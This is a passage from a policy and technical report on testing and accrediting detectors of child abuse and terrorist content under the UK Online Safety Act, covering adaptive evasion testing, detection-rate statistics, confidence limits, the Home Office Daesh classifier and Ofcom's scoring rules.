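Adaptive testing is legally harder than scoring a detector on a fixed set because it creates new material. In the UK, someone who alters an abuse image almost certainly "makes" another one, so only an authorised body could run the test on real CSAM. That body would also need a separate copy of the detector, because trying altered abuse images on a live service could spread them and trigger reports to the police. Researchers struggle to get access to CSAM even when they don't need to alter it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help check their results, but none had agreed by the time the paper was submitted.

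New images are harder still, since generating them for a test would mean producing realistic abuse material. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a way to check image generators for dangerous capabilities without prompting them to produce illegal output. That doesn't help with detectors, which have to be tested on images. But an authorised body that holds a large collection of unlisted images could let testers choose from it. If the detector missed several images of one kind, they would pick more of that kind next, so the test would still adapt without anyone creating new material.

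Text is easier to handle. Vidgen's annotators wrote their own entries, and those who took ideas from real hate sites had to change them substantially. Experts could do the same for terrorist propaganda.

A record of how testers evaded a detector also shows offenders how to do it. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to publish their code and models so that others can find mistakes, but if the developer of an abuse detector did that, offenders would have a private copy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel share their experimental code only with legitimate researchers who ask for it, after an ethical review. An evaluator could similarly give the developer the details needed for repairs and give buyers only the rates for each category of evasion. Buyers then have to trust the evaluator, so it helps if a second authorised body can repeat part of the test.

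Testing can also harm the testers. Vidgen and colleagues employed only 20 annotators over four months, partly because annotators needed training and welfare protection, and paid them £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage. Repeated exposure to child abuse images is likely to be much worse than writing hateful sentences, as those annotators did, and using new testers in each round exposes more people. Programs can make most of the attempts, leaving people to review the apparent successes. An evaluator can reduce exposure further by having testers develop their ideas on lawful images and use abuse images only for the final measurement.

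## Measuring and reporting resilience

A test can produce thousands of hits and misses, which the evaluator has to summarize in a few numbers for a buyer. The choice of numbers matters because the same results can support a detection rate of 90.6% or 40%.

### Average, worst category or forecast

Take an invented test of detector X on 1,000 altered items:

| Category | Items | Items flagged | Detection rate |
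|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| B | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| C | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 906 | 90.6% |

The average detection rate is accurate for this mix of items, but offenders have a good reason to change the mix, because 2% of items in category A get through, compared with 60% in category C. If half the items in A moved to C, the overall detection rate would fall to 70.3%. If every offender moved to C, it would fall to 40% with the same detector.

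The worst-category detection rate is the lowest of the separate rates, here 40%. A forecast mix replaces the test's proportions with the proportions someone expects in future:

D = q₁D₁ + q₂D₂ + … + qₖDₖ,

where Dᵢ is the detection rate in category i and qᵢ is that category's expected share of altered items.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) used the same three options for image-recognition models: an error rate weighted by how often attackers use each attack, the worst error rate, and a separate rate for each attack. It tested 16 models trained to resist attack, using nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case all of them did worse than random guessing. Those models are old and were built for a different task, so the result is mainly useful as a warning that a good average can hide poor worst-case performance.

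The average is the right figure for changes that nobody makes in response to the detector, such as compression by an app, as long as the test mix matches the service's. Otherwise it partly reflects how many items of each kind the tester collected. With equal numbers in the three categories, detector X would average 76%. A buyer who expects determined offenders should rely on the worst-category rate. A forecast mix is useful for planning, such as estimating next year's workload, but the forecaster has to explain where the shares came from.

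Forecasts can also help a buyer choose between detectors. Suppose detector Y catches 90% in A, 88% in B and 75% in C. On the test mix it averages 88.1%, slightly below X. If B stays at 20% of altered items, Y becomes the better detector once C exceeds about 16%. The buyer only needs to predict whether C's share is likely to rise from 10% to more than 16%, which seems quite likely because C is where X fails.

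Sellers can manipulate the worst-category rate by redrawing the categories. Merging B and C would raise it from 40% to 73%, so the evaluator should fix the categories before testing. Using many small categories can make the rate misleadingly low. If a detector's true rate is 90% in each of 20 categories and each has 50 test items, the lowest measured rate will typically be around 82% by chance. The evaluator can retest the worst category on new items and report that result too.

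The worst category in a test may not be the worst that exists. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found that existing defences for image-recognition models gave little protection against attacks that their developers hadn't trained for. Reports should therefore describe the figure as the result for the worst *tested* category.

### The cost of a higher detection rate

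On a service with 10 million uploads a day, nearly all of them lawful, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 wrong flags a day, and a rate of 0.5% produces about 50,000.

Suppose the operator of detector X lowers the score needed for a flag, and detection in category C rises from 40% to 55% while the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The operator could truthfully announce a 15-point gain in the hardest category, but the change would also produce 40,000 more wrong flags every day. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each, that adds about 333 hours of review a day, or more than 40 people on eight-hour shifts.

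The number of extra wrong flags for each extra illegal item caught is

(L × ΔF) / (M × ΔD),

where L and M are the daily numbers of lawful and illegal uploads, and ΔF and ΔD are the rises in the false positive rate and the detection rate. If 100 category C items arrive each day, the detector catches 15 more of them, at a cost of about 2,700 wrong flags each. (Any extra catches in A and B would lower that figure.) A service might accept this if a wrong flag leads only to a quick check by a moderator. It would be much harder to defend if the service suspended accounts automatically.

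To show that an update has improved the detector and not just moved its threshold, the developer can set the old and new versions to the same false positive rate and compare their detection rates.

### The Home Office classifier

In February 2018, the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* announced a classifier for videos by Daesh (Islamic State). The department and ASI Data Science developed it with £600,000 of public money. According to the announcement, tests showed that it could detect 94% of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy".

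The second figure measures false positives. ASI said the tool typically flagged 0.005% of uploads that weren't Islamic State videos, or 250 a day on a site with five million daily uploads, according to the BBC's *UK unveils extremism blocking tool*. Calling this "accuracy" makes the claim sound better than it is, because a detector that never flags anything is also highly accurate when nearly all uploads are lawful.

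The Home Office also said that only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need human review. Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* reports that the department and ASI later admitted this was wrong. The 50 are the lawful videos the tool would wrongly flag, and reviewers can't identify them without checking everything it flags. If the million included 100 Daesh videos, the tool would also flag about 94 of those, so reviewers would have to check about 144 videos.

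ASI measured its tool's 0.005% false positive rate on a random sample of videos, few of which would resemble Daesh propaganda. If 100 out of a million such videos were news reports or other lawful footage from the Syrian war, the tool could wrongly flag half of them and nothing else, and its false positive rate would still be 0.005%. ASI told Channel 4 that it had tested the tool on the examples most likely to trick it, but its representative didn't know whether the tool flagged footage of the Syrian conflict more often.

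The 94% detection rate also might not apply to homemade videos by Daesh supporters. ASI had concentrated on official or quasi-official videos from Daesh's media agencies, and its representative suggested that supporters' videos might not be included. The announcement gave the number of training videos (over 1,000) but not the number of test videos. If the detector caught 94 of 100 test videos, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 98%.

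None of the published figures measured resilience to evasion. The Home Office gave no detection rate for altered copies and didn't say whether anyone had tested the detector on any. But it reported that Daesh supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017, including 145 new ones in the second half of the year. Offenders who switch platforms that readily can avoid a good detector by posting on platforms that haven't installed it.

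A 94% detection rate with so few false positives would be very useful against unaltered official videos. But the announcement should have limited the claim to those videos and said that the false positive rate came from a random sample.

### Confidence limits

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it flags all of n independent test items is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

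m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a detector misses nothing in 300 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a study suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. It is just as useful to ask how thoroughly testers looked for ways to evade a detector.

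Ruling out a lower failure rate takes more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, while ruling out a 0.1% rate takes nearly 3,000. Kaur was writing about safety tests of AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors.

Most tests will find some misses. If a detector stops 180 of 200 images, its measured rate is 90%, but the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 86%. To support a claim that the true rate is at least 90% with the same confidence, the detector would have to miss no more than 12 of the 200.

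These calculations assume that each item is an independent trial. Suppose the 300 items are ten altered copies of each of 30 images. Copies of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 300 unrelated items. A standard approximation divides the number of items by

1 + (c − 1)ρ,

where c is the number of copies per image and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. With c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 items are worth about 158, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is about 5.5%. A test with no misses provides no estimate of ρ, so the evaluator has to take it from other tests or assume a cautious value.

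Adaptive tests need even more care because each attempt builds on the last. Kaur argues that an expert's campaign of a hundred such attempts is therefore one trial. If three testers each make 100 attempts and all fail, the evaluator has three trials, not 300, and the 95% upper limit on the share of similar campaigns that would succeed is 63%. A useful limit would require many more testers, which is expensive. Even if the evaluator cannot afford them, the report should not count attempts as trials.

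Even perfect statistics describe only items like those in the test. If all 300 items came from category A, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for category A, but an offender who switches to category C will still get 60% of items through. Kaur notes that, in general, a clean result on one mix of inputs sets no upper limit on failures in another unless there is reason to think the two are related. Offenders deliberately break that connection by looking for items unlike the ones the detector handles well. The evaluator should therefore state which category the confidence limit applies to and avoid presenting it as a limit on what offenders can do.

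### Measuring the offender's effort

Evaluators can instead report how much work it takes to get past the detector. The simplest measure is the number of attempts before the first miss, recorded for each image during an adaptive test. Plotting the share of images on which every attempt so far has failed against the number of attempts shows the detection rate for any limit on attempts.

An average number of attempts is much less reliable than a curve showing the share of images that got through by each attempt. Suppose testers try up to 30 times to get each of 100 images past a detector, and ten get through, after four attempts on average. Reporting an average of four would understate the detector's resilience because it leaves out the 90 images that never got through. Counting those 90 as 30 attempts each gives an average of 27.4, but that mostly reflects the 30-attempt limit. The report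 should say that 10% of images got through within 30 attempts and include the curve.

An automated attempt may take a second and a manual one an hour, so the report should include working hours, computing costs and the testers' level of skill. It should also separate the effort of finding a method that gets past the detector from the effort of reusing that method. If the first success takes 40 hours and each later one takes a minute, the difficulty of the first success protects the service only until someone shares the method.

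Effort figures from different tests often can't be compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for generative AI tests that report the share of attacks that succeed. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. One of their examples is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing one detector's evasion rate after 10 attempts with another's after 30 is the same mistake.

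How evaluators combine attempts can matter even more. Suppose testers make 30 attempts on each of 100 images, and 30 of the images get through once each. The detector stopped 99% of the 3,000 attempts, but it stopped every attempt for only 70% of the images. The second figure is the relevant one for an offender who needs only one copy to get through.

### Combined systems

Many services run hash matching and a classifier together and flag an item if either one does. Suppose that, of 100 heavily altered images, hash matching misses 60 and the classifier misses 50. If the failures were unrelated, about 30 images would get past both, and the combined detection rate would be about 70%. But the same alteration may defeat both methods, so all 50 images the classifier misses could also get past hash matching. The combined rate would then be only 50%, no better than the classifier's alone.

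The evaluator of a layered detection system has to run the whole system on the altered items and record which layers flagged each one. Results on ordinary copies aren't a substitute, because layers that miss different ordinary images may all miss the same heavily altered one. Adaptive testers should also work against the complete system, because they may find a change that defeats every layer.

Extra layers also add false positives. If hash matching wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful uploads and the classifier 0.4%, the combined rate could be as high as 0.5%.

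For this reason, the National Crime Agency suggested assessing whole processes, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026). Ofcom accredits individual products, so a service that combines several may itself have to test the combination.

### What to report, and to whom

A good report gives enough detail for someone else to check the claim and repeat the test. Kaur proposes a template that includes the exact numbers of trials and failures, what counts as a trial, and how closely related the items are. The sample questions in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) make reporting the false positive rate mandatory. Other questions cover variation in the results, difficult cases, how the developer sets thresholds, and whether anyone independent has verified the figures.

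Some of this information would help offenders, so the evaluator should write a public version and a confidential one:

| Subject | Public version | Added for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Product, version and test date | Exact settings and threshold |
| Scope | Types of content, languages and exclusions | Detailed labelling rules |
| Test items | Numbers, age and general sources | Named datasets and sampling method |
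| Evasion | Broad categories, testers' knowledge and attempts allowed | Specific alterations and their strengths |
| Detection | Average and worst-category rates, with confidence limits | Results for every alteration and each layer |
| False positives | Rates for ordinary uploads and near neighbours, with daily numbers | Results at other thresholds |
| Effort | Share of items past the detector at each attempt limit | Records of successful attempts |
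| Weaknesses | Whether serious ones remain | Descriptions and repair plans |
| Independence | Who ran the test and who paid | Contracts and possible conflicts of interest |

For detector X, with the false positive rates invented as well, the public summary might read:

> An independent evaluator tested version 4 of the detector in November 2026 on 1,000 altered copies of listed images, with one attempt per image. The detector flagged 90.6% of the copies overall and 40% in the worst tested category (95% confidence interval 30% to 50%). At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 2% of adult pornography and 0.1% of ordinary lawful uploads, which is about 10,000 a day on a service with 10 million such uploads a day. The test did not cover new images, video, text or repeated attempts.

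The main argument for secrecy is that describing a successful alteration saves offenders the work of finding it. ASI briefed reporters on its classifier off the record and asked them not to publish the classifier's precise method. While considering independent testing, Ofcom proposed not to name the datasets it collected unless it had to, which would also make it harder for developers to train on them. Suppliers also want to protect commercial information.

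The argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't correct errors they can't see. Anyone could check the Home Office's arithmetic about human review, but Channel 4 couldn't judge how well targeted the tool was without knowing which videos ASI had used. Keeping a weakness secret can also protect the seller from embarrassment while doing little to stop offenders, who may find it by watching which uploads a service blocks. PUBLIC's feasibility study for Ofcom concluded that an effective accreditation scheme should be transparent and independent. In its sample scoring, Ofcom gives five points out of five for test documentation that all stakeholders can see, and one point if only the developer's staff can see it.

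Both arguments are sound, but they mostly apply to different information. Detection rates, sample sizes and false positive rates let buyers check a claim without showing anyone how to evade the detector. The specific alterations and successful examples would show how, and the public gains little from seeing them. It is harder to decide whether to name the category on which the detector performs worst. Saying that hash matching misses new images reveals nothing new, but naming a narrow kind of alteration could direct offenders to it. The evaluator can publish the rate and withhold the name until the developer has repaired the weakness, with a set date for the regulator to reconsider the decision. Serious buyers should be able to see the withheld results under a confidentiality agreement, since they have to decide before that date whether to install the detector.

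## Judging the evidence: the UK accreditation standards

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order an online service to use a particular detector, but an assessor must first judge the evidence that the detector is accurate. In this process, called accreditation, the assessor marks the developer's documents and test results. On the sample questions Ofcom has published, a detector could pass with no acceptable evidence of how it handles simulated attacks.

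### What accreditation is for

A Technology Notice applies to one provider. According to Ofcom's summary of the law, a Notice can require the provider to use an accredited detector to find terrorism content that users share publicly, or CSEA content that they share publicly or privately. For CSEA content, Ofcom can instead require the provider to use its best endeavours to develop or source a detector that meets the Minimum Standards. This power is more controversial than Ofcom's codes of practice because it extends to private messages, while the codes can't recommend automated scanning of private content.

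Accreditation only makes a detector eligible for use in a Notice. Ofcom doesn't endorse the products it accredits, and it might never require anyone to use them. Developers apply voluntarily, one product at a time. Cyacomb, which makes detection tools, suggested that the Act might allow Ofcom to accredit hash matching as a whole, but Ofcom replied that this could undermine the purpose of the standards.

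That purpose is mainly to protect lawful users. Ofcom describes accreditation as one of the Act's safeguards, intended to reduce the risk that services wrongly identify legal content. This helps to explain why the standards are strictest about measuring performance, where developers must report the false positive rate, and much less demanding about evasion. A detector that offenders can easily evade fails to protect children, but the evasion doesn't cause legal content to be removed.

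The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. The wording and marks quoted below come from the draft that Ofcom published on 8 May. The Secretary of State could have changed them, so applicants should check every figure against the September text.

No accredited detector appears to exist yet. In May, Ofcom hadn't decided whether to assess detectors itself or appoint someone else. PUBLIC, the consultancy that studied the scheme for Ofcom, expected design and set-up to take 6 to 14 months and each accreditation 4 to 9 months. If design work started in September 2026, the scheme would open between March and November 2027, and the first accredited detectors would follow between July 2027 and August 2028. Ofcom may have started earlier, which would bring these dates forward. Ofcom can't order a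 service to use a particular detector until one has been accredited, but the published standards should be enough for it to order a service to develop or source a CSEA detector.

### How the marks add up

Ofcom's draft has four Principles. Technical Performance covers how well the developer has tested the detector, and on what data. Fairness covers bias and whether people can understand the detector's decisions. Robustness covers reliable operation in difficult or unexpected conditions, including attacks. Maintainability covers keeping the detector accurate over time. The Principles contain 16 Objectives between them, and Ofcom will set questions on each one.

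The assessor grades the developer's evidence on each question. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, and evidence with notable limitations earns 1. The assessor gives 0 if the evidence falls short of that or appears misleading or inaccurate. For an Objective with n questions and grades g₁ to gₙ, the score out of 100 is

100 × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / 5n.

The assessor works out a Principle's score with the same formula, using all the questions under that Principle. An Objective with seven questions therefore counts for more than an Objective with three. The Overall Score is

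0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M,

where T, F, R and M are the scores for the four Principles. To gain accreditation, a detector has to reach every one of these marks:

| Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Performance Metrics (Objective 1.1) | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 Objectives | 40 |
| Each Principle | 60 |
| Overall Score | 60 |

The final pass mark, for the Overall Score, has no effect on whether a detector passes. If all four Principles score at least 60, their weighted average must also be at least 60. The weights therefore change only the Overall Score a developer receives.

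A developer with limited evidence on every question earns 1 point out of 5 for each, so it scores 20 and fails every Objective. A developer that earns either 1 point or 5 on each question needs 5 on a quarter of them to reach 40, on half to reach 60, and on three quarters to reach 80.

Ofcom's sample list has five questions on Performance Metrics, and a developer would need full marks on at least four to pass. For full marks on the first, it must show that someone independent has verified the detector's performance, with statistically robust results and a breakdown of false positives. It could score 1 point there and still pass with 84 if it got full marks on the other four. But one of those, on difficult cases and unfamiliar data, also requires independent evaluations for full marks. Most successful applicants would therefore need some outside checking, which makes the audit stricter than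 a review of the developer's own claims.

Ofcom's draft sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate, so the mark of 80 does not refer to an 80% detection rate. A thorough, independently verified study that found a detection rate of 70% could in principle earn full marks if the developer had used the results to decide where the detector was suitable for use. There is a case for this, since one minimum rate could hardly suit both a hash-matching tool for known images and a classifier for terrorist text. But a buyer can't infer from accreditation that a detector catches any particular share of illegal items.

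### The Objective on evasion

Objective 3.5, the last of the five under Robustness, covers detecting and mitigating threats. The developer must have safeguards against deliberate and accidental threats, and the detector must be able to "effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks" while staying accurate. Ofcom defines an adversarial attack as manipulating input data to deceive the technology into making errors.

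That definition fits altered copies well but new material less well, because someone who generates an abuse image may not intend to deceive a detector, and there is no manipulated original. Developers' evidence on new material would mostly come under Technical Performance, where the draft calls for test data diverse enough to show how the detector handles items unlike those used in development. Neither Principle covers offenders who move to another service, which is reasonable because no single product can prevent that.

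Ofcom published three illustrative questions for Objective 3.5:

| Subject | Evidence for 1 point | Evidence for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing circumvention, including methods tested to cut false positives or missed items | Documented measures, with limited testing | Suitable measures and testing, detailed documents and regular monitoring |
| Adapting to new kinds of alteration as they emerge | Some adaptation, limited in scope or effect, with few updates | A suitable strategy, detailed documents, regular monitoring and proactive updates |
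| Handling advanced attacks, with evidence from simulations | Defences in place, with minimal evidence that they work | Suitable defences, detailed documents, regular testing and proactive measures |

Only the third question requires evidence from simulated attacks, and Ofcom would expect records of how the developer ran the simulations and the results. Ofcom doesn't specify how much the simulated attacker should know, how many attempts the attacker gets, or whether the testers should change their methods in response to the detector. The hypothetical company in the earlier examples could repeat a fixed-alteration test every few months and submit it as regular testing. One expert assessor might refuse full marks because nobody had tried to adapt to the detector, but another could reasonably read "suitable" more generously.

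The sample questions under Objective 3.5 also don't require a worst-category detection rate. The developer of Detector X, the invented product that flagged 90.6% of altered copies overall but only 40% in its worst category, could give only the first figure in its application. Ofcom ought to learn of the second from one of the Performance Metrics questions, which asks about scenarios in which missed items are more common. That depends on whether the developer has looked for such scenarios and reports them honestly.

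Developers who can't lawfully see abuse images still have to meet Objective 3.5, so they would need to simulate attacks on lawful stand-ins or ask an authorised body to run them on real material. Ofcom can leave out of the scoring three other Objectives, which cover bias, data processing and expert checking of outputs, if a developer had no access to the data and gives a valid reason for having no evidence.

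### Passing with a zero for simulated attacks

Suppose a developer has excellent evidence on the first question, limited evidence on the second and nothing acceptable on the third. Its grades are 5, 1 and 0, which add up to 6 points out of 15. That is a score of 40, exactly the pass mark. Other combinations give these results:

| Grades on the three questions, in any order | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
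| 1, 1, 1 | 20 | Fail |
| 5, 0, 0 | 33 | Fail |
| 5, 1, 0 | 40 | Pass |
| 5, 1, 1 | 47 | Pass |
| 5, 5, 0 | 67 | Pass |

A developer can earn 1 point on the third question just by having defences in place, with minimal evidence that they work. A zero means that it hasn't shown even that, or that its evidence appears misleading. Misleading evidence therefore scores the same as missing evidence in the formula, although an assessor who caught a developer misleading Ofcom would presumably read the rest of the application with more suspicion, and Ofcom plans to require a senior person at the company to sign off the application form.

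Most developers who do well on the first question could probably get at least 1 point on the third, so a score of 47 is more likely than 40. The higher score would hardly help the buyer, since 1 point still means minimal evidence that the detector resists attack.

A weak result on Objective 3.5 barely shows in the higher-level scores. Ofcom's sample list has 20 questions under Robustness:

| Robustness Objective | Sample questions | Share of Overall Score |
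|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Secure development | 7 | 10.5% |
| 3.2 Consistent performance | 3 | 4.5% |
| 3.3 Incidents and recovery | 4 | 6% |
| 3.4 Services, devices and demand | 3 | 4.5% |
| 3.5 Threats | 3 | 4.5% |

If the developer with grades of 5, 1 and 0 gets full marks on the other 17 questions, its Robustness score is 91 out of 100. Most of those marks would come from matters such as who can export sensitive data, how the developer recovers from a system failure, and whether the detector copes with a slow network. These are worth checking, but they have little to do with whether an altered image evades the detector. Anyone who saw only the score would still think the detector was very hard to evade.

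The 4.5% share slightly understates how much evidence on altered content counts. Under Performance Metrics, Ofcom also asks how a detector copes with unfamiliar data and with differences such as image resolution, so a detector that does poorly on content altered by ordinary handling could lose marks there too. Objective 3.5 also has a pass mark of 40, so a developer with grades of 5, 0 and 0 on it would fail even with full marks on everything else and an Overall Score of 97. The low score on evasion would matter only because a detector must pass every Objective, a rule Ofcom adopted after hearing concerns about users' rights in its consultation.

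This arithmetic depends on the sample questions, which Ofcom calls illustrative and non-exhaustive and expects to change as the scheme matures and technology advances. The questions aren't part of the Minimum Standards, so Ofcom can rewrite them without asking the Secretary of State to approve new standards.

It could fix the problem by asking more questions about attacks. For example, it could replace the third question with four, covering the results of fixed-alteration and adaptive tests, the detection rate for the worst category, and how detection falls as the number of attempts rises. Objective 3.5 would then have six questions worth 30 points. A developer with no acceptable answer to any of the four new questions could score at most 10 out of 30 (33%) and would fail.

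### Audit or independent testing

Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, proposed an audit-based assessment for every applicant. It also proposed independent performance testing as a possible second stage for detectors that passed the audit. Ofcom's final advice kept the audit but dropped the testing, for what MLex summarises as legal, technical and cost reasons.

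The legal and technical reasons are closely connected, because whoever ran the tests would have to hold illegal content lawfully and securely. PUBLIC called independent testing the most complex and expensive part of the scheme, and estimated the costs with and without it:

| | Start-up year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

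Over the start-up year and four years of operation, the audit alone would cost about £0.8 million to £4.3 million, and the audit and testing together about £2.6 million to £13.7 million. Testing therefore adds about £1.7 million using the low estimates and £9.4 million using the high ones. These figures are rough because PUBLIC had only seven survey responses on costs and resources.

Cost is a weak reason to leave out testing if it falls at the low end of the range. The Home Office spent £600,000 developing a single classifier for Daesh videos, and a Technology Notice could affect the private messages of millions of people. Cost is a much more serious objection at the high end, especially as developers would have costs of their own.

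Ofcom was also worried about putting off applicants. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 per accreditation period, but nobody has to apply, and without an accredited detector Ofcom can't issue a Notice ordering a service to use one. Ofcom says this is partly why it tried to keep the standards no higher than necessary. It also says that if no detector met them, probably none was accurate enough, and being unable to issue a Notice would then be in line with the Act. That reasoning would apply equally to detectors that failed an independent test, but not to good detectors whose developers never apply because testing costs too much. The deterrent effect is therefore the better argument against requiring independent tests.

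The strongest argument for independent testing comes from Ofcom's reply to Videntifier. Ofcom said there that it can't easily tell whether a developer ran a prescribed test honestly. It will have at least as much trouble with a test that the developer designed and ran on data it chose. The marks for independent verification reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the developer may still choose and pay the verifier.

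Respondents to the consultation wanted different things from accreditation, and several of their requests conflict:

- **Police.** The National Crime Agency wanted common test data, which an audit of separate tests doesn't provide. It also told Ofcom that assessors would need a high level of expertise, and that Ofcom should have a transparent way to deal with conflicts of interest. If Ofcom appointed several assessors, it would have to make sure they all applied the same standards.
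- **Child safety groups.** The IWF and the children's charity NSPCC raised concerns about cost or complexity, but they also wanted accreditation to become a publicly recognised mark. The IWF compared it to the BSI Kitemark, a British product safety symbol. Ofcom rejected the comparison because accreditation isn't an endorsement.
- **Companies.** Google wanted applicants to have flexibility over which metrics they submit. It also warned that sending details of detection methods to an outside assessor would increase the risk of leaks that help offenders evade them. X wanted continuous evaluation on its own platform instead of tests on hypothetical services. Cyacomb feared that the audit would favour products already in use at large scale, and Ofcom reworded some Objectives so that developers can rely more on test evidence.
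- **Civil liberties groups.** Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and the Open Rights Group wanted a human rights impact assessment within accreditation. The Open Rights Group's campaign also asked Ofcom to assess new risks that detectors create, such as weaker encryption.

The consultation drew more than 800 responses, of which 782 were linked to the Open Rights Group's campaign, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its annual report on notices*. This shows that many people object to the power, but it is little evidence of which way of assessing detectors is better. Better testing wouldn't satisfy most of these objections, because even a perfectly accurate detector has to examine private messages to find illegal ones.

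The child safety groups' two wishes are hard to reconcile. A cheap, simple audit might attract more applicants, but the public would be wrong to treat the result like a safety mark. Developers also want something like a safety mark. PUBLIC found that their willingness to apply depended partly on gaining credibility and easier access to customers. If companies advertise accreditation as proof of quality, few buyers may see Ofcom's statement that it isn't an endorsement.

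One respondent pointed Ofcom to face technology evaluations by NIST, the US standards institute, and praised their quick turnaround. NIST runs companies' software on its own collections of images, so its evaluations show that a public body can test commercial products independently and repeatedly. The main obstacle to doing the same in the UK is that abuse images, unlike portraits, are illegal to hold.

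That obstacle affects only the measurement of detection rates, because a tester can measure false positives with lawful images alone. Since accreditation exists largely to protect lawful content, Ofcom could have required independent testing of false positives and left detection rates to the audit. Buyers would still learn nothing about evasion, but developers could no longer choose easy lawful images to make their detectors look more accurate.

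### REPHRAIN's evaluation of tools for encrypted services

Some respondents preferred the way the research centre REPHRAIN had evaluated five prototypes from the Safety Tech Challenge Fund. The fund was a government programme for tools that prevent or detect CSAM in end-to-end encrypted services. The Internet Society told Ofcom that REPHRAIN's framework was a good example of an evaluation centred on human rights.

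REPHRAIN's criteria included fairness, maintainability, and a single objective covering effective performance, robustness and scalability. Ofcom considers these criteria close to its own Principles. The clearest difference is that REPHRAIN included a formal human rights impact assessment, tied to the kind of service on which the tools would run. Ofcom agrees that such an assessment is necessary but plans to carry it out when considering a Notice, because it won't know during accreditation which service might have to use the detector.

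Privacy was easier for REPHRAIN to assess because all five prototypes were for encrypted services, so it could ask how scanning would affect their users' privacy. Ofcom has to accredit products for search engines, public social media and private messaging under one set of standards. It will still have some information about how a product would be used, because its sample application form asks whether the product is for messaging, search or livestreaming, and whether people will review what it flags. For a product designed only for private messages, an assessor could identify most of the privacy questions during accreditation, even without knowing the name of the service.

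A prototype also has no ordinary users, so no set of criteria will let evaluators count its false positives on real uploads or see how offenders respond to it. They can simulate both, but the results depend on how well the simulation matches a service that doesn't exist yet. Ofcom will face the same problem with any detector that nobody has deployed. It decided to accept test evidence for such products. That seems right, because otherwise only established companies could apply.

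### What Ofcom checks before issuing a Notice

Ofcom's main reply to critics who wanted tests on real services is that accreditation is too early a stage for such tests. Before issuing a Notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, an expert it appoints. The expert may look at how much illegal content the service has, how well its existing systems work and where an accredited detector could fit in. Ofcom thinks a Notice is unlikely to be justified if the service's own technology already works well enough.

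Ofcom must then send the provider a Warning Notice and consider its response. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, the provider receives the skilled person's report at the same time as the notice, and Ofcom will assess in every case whether the provider could technically comply. Ofcom will also take account of the cost.

Ofcom can issue the Notice only if it considers doing so necessary and proportionate. The Act requires it to weigh the amount of illegal content and the severity of the harm against the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism. It must also consider whether something less intrusive would significantly reduce the illegal content. Ofcom expects to look at the detector's false positive rate and can specify which hash databases the service must use. It will also consider whether to have an independent party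 test the detector's compatibility with the service.

It makes sense to judge false positives at this stage because they depend heavily on what lawful material the service carries. Resistance to evasion also depends on the service. A tester can find out only at this stage how many attempts users can make, whether they can see what the service blocks, and whether the detector will run on their phones.

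But compatibility testing is optional, and Ofcom describes its purpose as finding out whether a detector suits a platform. Ofcom hasn't committed to including altered material. A test could measure false positives on the service's ordinary uploads, but measuring detection of altered CSAM would raise the same legal problems that counted against independent testing during accreditation. A service could therefore have to install a detector that no independent body had tested against evasion.

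Ofcom could close most of this gap by asking an authorised body to test the detector on altered copies before each Notice, using the attempt limits and offender knowledge that apply on that service. The body would need to test only the few detectors Ofcom was seriously considering, not the products of all 40 to 80 applicants. The result would matter throughout the life of the Notice, which can stay in force for up to three years after the compliance deadline, because offenders could spend all of that time looking for ways around the detector.

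## Finding and repairing failures after deployment

A detector that passes every test before release can start missing illegal content a month later. The service may not notice, because its statistics come mainly from items the detector flagged, and a missed item looks like a lawful upload.

### Why live statistics mislead

The number of illegal items a detector flags is the number uploaded times the detection rate. The service sees only the number flagged, so it can't tell from a drop in flags alone whether users uploaded fewer illegal items or the detector missed more of them. Suppose users upload 1,000 illegal items in January and the detector flags 900, but in June it flags 630. Illegal uploads may have fallen to 700 with the detector still catching 90% of them, or they may have stayed at 1,000 while the detection rate fell to 63%.

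Moderators mostly review what the detector flagged, so their decisions show what share of flags were correct but aren't enough to tell how much material the detector missed. The share of correct flags could stay at 95% all year while offenders learned to get half their uploads through.

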